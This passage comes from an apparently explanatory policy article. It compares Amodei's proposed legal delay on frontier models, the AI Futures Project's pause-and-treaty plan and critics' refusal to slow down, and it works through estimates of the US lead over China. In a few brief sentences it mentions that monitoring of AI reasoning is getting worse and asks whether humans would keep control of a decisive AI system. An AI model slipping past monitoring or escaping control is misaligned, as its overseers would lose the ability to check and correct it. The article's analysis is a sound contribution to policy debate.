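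Lifland acknowledges that the assumption about small improvements is generous. Amodei's proposed law would cover only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could try to avoid it by making many small upgrades and using each one immediately. Evaluators would have to judge when the upgrades together amounted to a new model. They would also need to check which projects the model worked on, since its coding help could go towards a safety test or a more capable successor.

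Anthropic's 14-day training delay is far shorter than the period Amodei wants written into law. Lifland thinks the delay is useful partly as practice, and would make the legal period longer than 90 days.

### Three answers to the problem of other developers

Amodei, the AI Futures Project and critics of any slowdown disagree mainly about what to do with developers who won't slow down voluntarily, particularly those in China:

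| | Amodei | AI Futures Project | Critics of a slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| What American companies should do | Slow down without losing their lead | Pause AI research as soon as possible | Keep going at full speed |
| How to deal with China | Restrict its access to chips, and seek coordination | Use the pause to seek an agreement | Stay ahead of it |
| How to check compliance | Evaluators inside companies and government tests | International verification | No slowdown to check |

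#### Slowing down at home

Amodei rejects a full pause, partly because he thinks democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. Under his proposed law, the American government could block a company from training a model, using it internally, or releasing it. The law would go much further than the reporting that California's SB 53 requires, and it would avoid the antitrust problems of a private agreement.

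Evaluators inside American companies can't check what Chinese developers are doing, and Amodei mostly proposes to slow China down whether or not it cooperates. He supports three bills on chips and export controls, listed in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), and has called for action against large-scale distillation. Anthropic believes that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power, although it describes Chinese laboratories as "not far behind" in model intelligence.

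A short lead limits how much time this plan can gain. Suppose American companies are nine months ahead and slow to half speed while Chinese companies continue at their current pace. The Chinese companies would catch up after 18 months, during which the Americans would have made nine months of normal progress. The Americans would therefore have gained nine months for safety work, the same length as their lead. Amodei estimates the lead at 6 to 12 months, so by his estimate they could gain a year at most, although he hopes for a year or two.

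The Americans could gain more if export controls slowed Chinese companies down, or if those companies were relying on American models to make progress. The Americans would gain less if someone stole their unused research.

The Toda Peace Institute objects that countries are unlikely to cooperate with rules that advanced democracies wrote without them, and that the dangers Amodei describes extend beyond democracies. Amodei wants coordination with China, and has praised the White House for moving to set up a hotline between the two countries for reporting AI incidents. But a hotline is far less than an agreement on the speed of development, and in September Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety.

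#### Pausing to seek an agreement

Lifland thinks reducing the danger to a very low level would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China. The AI Futures Project therefore wants America to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks fail and the Chinese leadership seems set on racing to superintelligence, America would resume development as slowly as it could without losing the race, while trying to slow China down.

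Lifland suggests a draft treaty from 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, as one model. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would limit the computing used to train an AI model, and would ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to enforce. Since the members wouldn't trust one another, inspectors would track AI chips and check what they were used for.

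Large collections of chips are easier to find than a few researchers working on better algorithms. If that research continued in secret, the inspectors' job would also get harder over time, because each improvement would let a developer build the same model with fewer chips. The draft acknowledges that advances in AI could make the treaty less effective and that the political will to adopt it doesn't exist yet.

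A pause before any agreement would also use up America's lead. If China continued at its normal speed, its companies would catch up in 6 to 12 months by Amodei's estimate. That is very little time for countries that distrust each other to negotiate and set up inspections. However, a pause would be a far greater sacrifice than a six-week delay, so it would be more likely to convince China that American warnings about AI are sincere.

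#### Refusing to slow down

Critics of both plans expect less careful developers to take the lead. An article by Leavy (2026) is headlined *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. When the staff letter came out in July, the policy analyst Adam Thierer warned that a global body for slowing AI would not restrain China and would leave America more vulnerable.

Some Chinese commentary supports this prediction. Huxiu's *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* ("We must not be scared by Silicon Valley's 'AI brakes' talk", 2026) urges China to keep its own pace. It argues that a follower who slows down will never catch up, and that international standards and outside audits would turn the current leaders' advantage into law. It also argues that Pachocki contradicts himself in his September essay, because he admits that researchers are getting worse at monitoring AI's reasoning but wants to use an automated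 AI researcher to help solve the problem.

This is one commentary, not Chinese government policy, and it objects partly to the terms of a slowdown. An agreement that let China catch up in some areas, or gave it an equal say over inspections, might address some of its objections. American companies would have to accept losing part of their lead.

The critics' position is the easiest to put into practice because nobody has to verify anything, but it doesn't address accidents at the leading companies, such as the attack on Hugging Face. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that America can't simply stop while China continues, but asks why anyone should assume that America would still control an AI system powerful enough to decide the contest between the two countries.

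The objection also doesn't apply equally to every kind of slowdown. If Anthropic's training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, China gains almost nothing. The objection is stronger against a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which would postpone TED-AI by 3.5 to 5 months. If Chinese companies kept their usual pace, that delay would use up about 30% to 80% of the American lead as Amodei estimates it.
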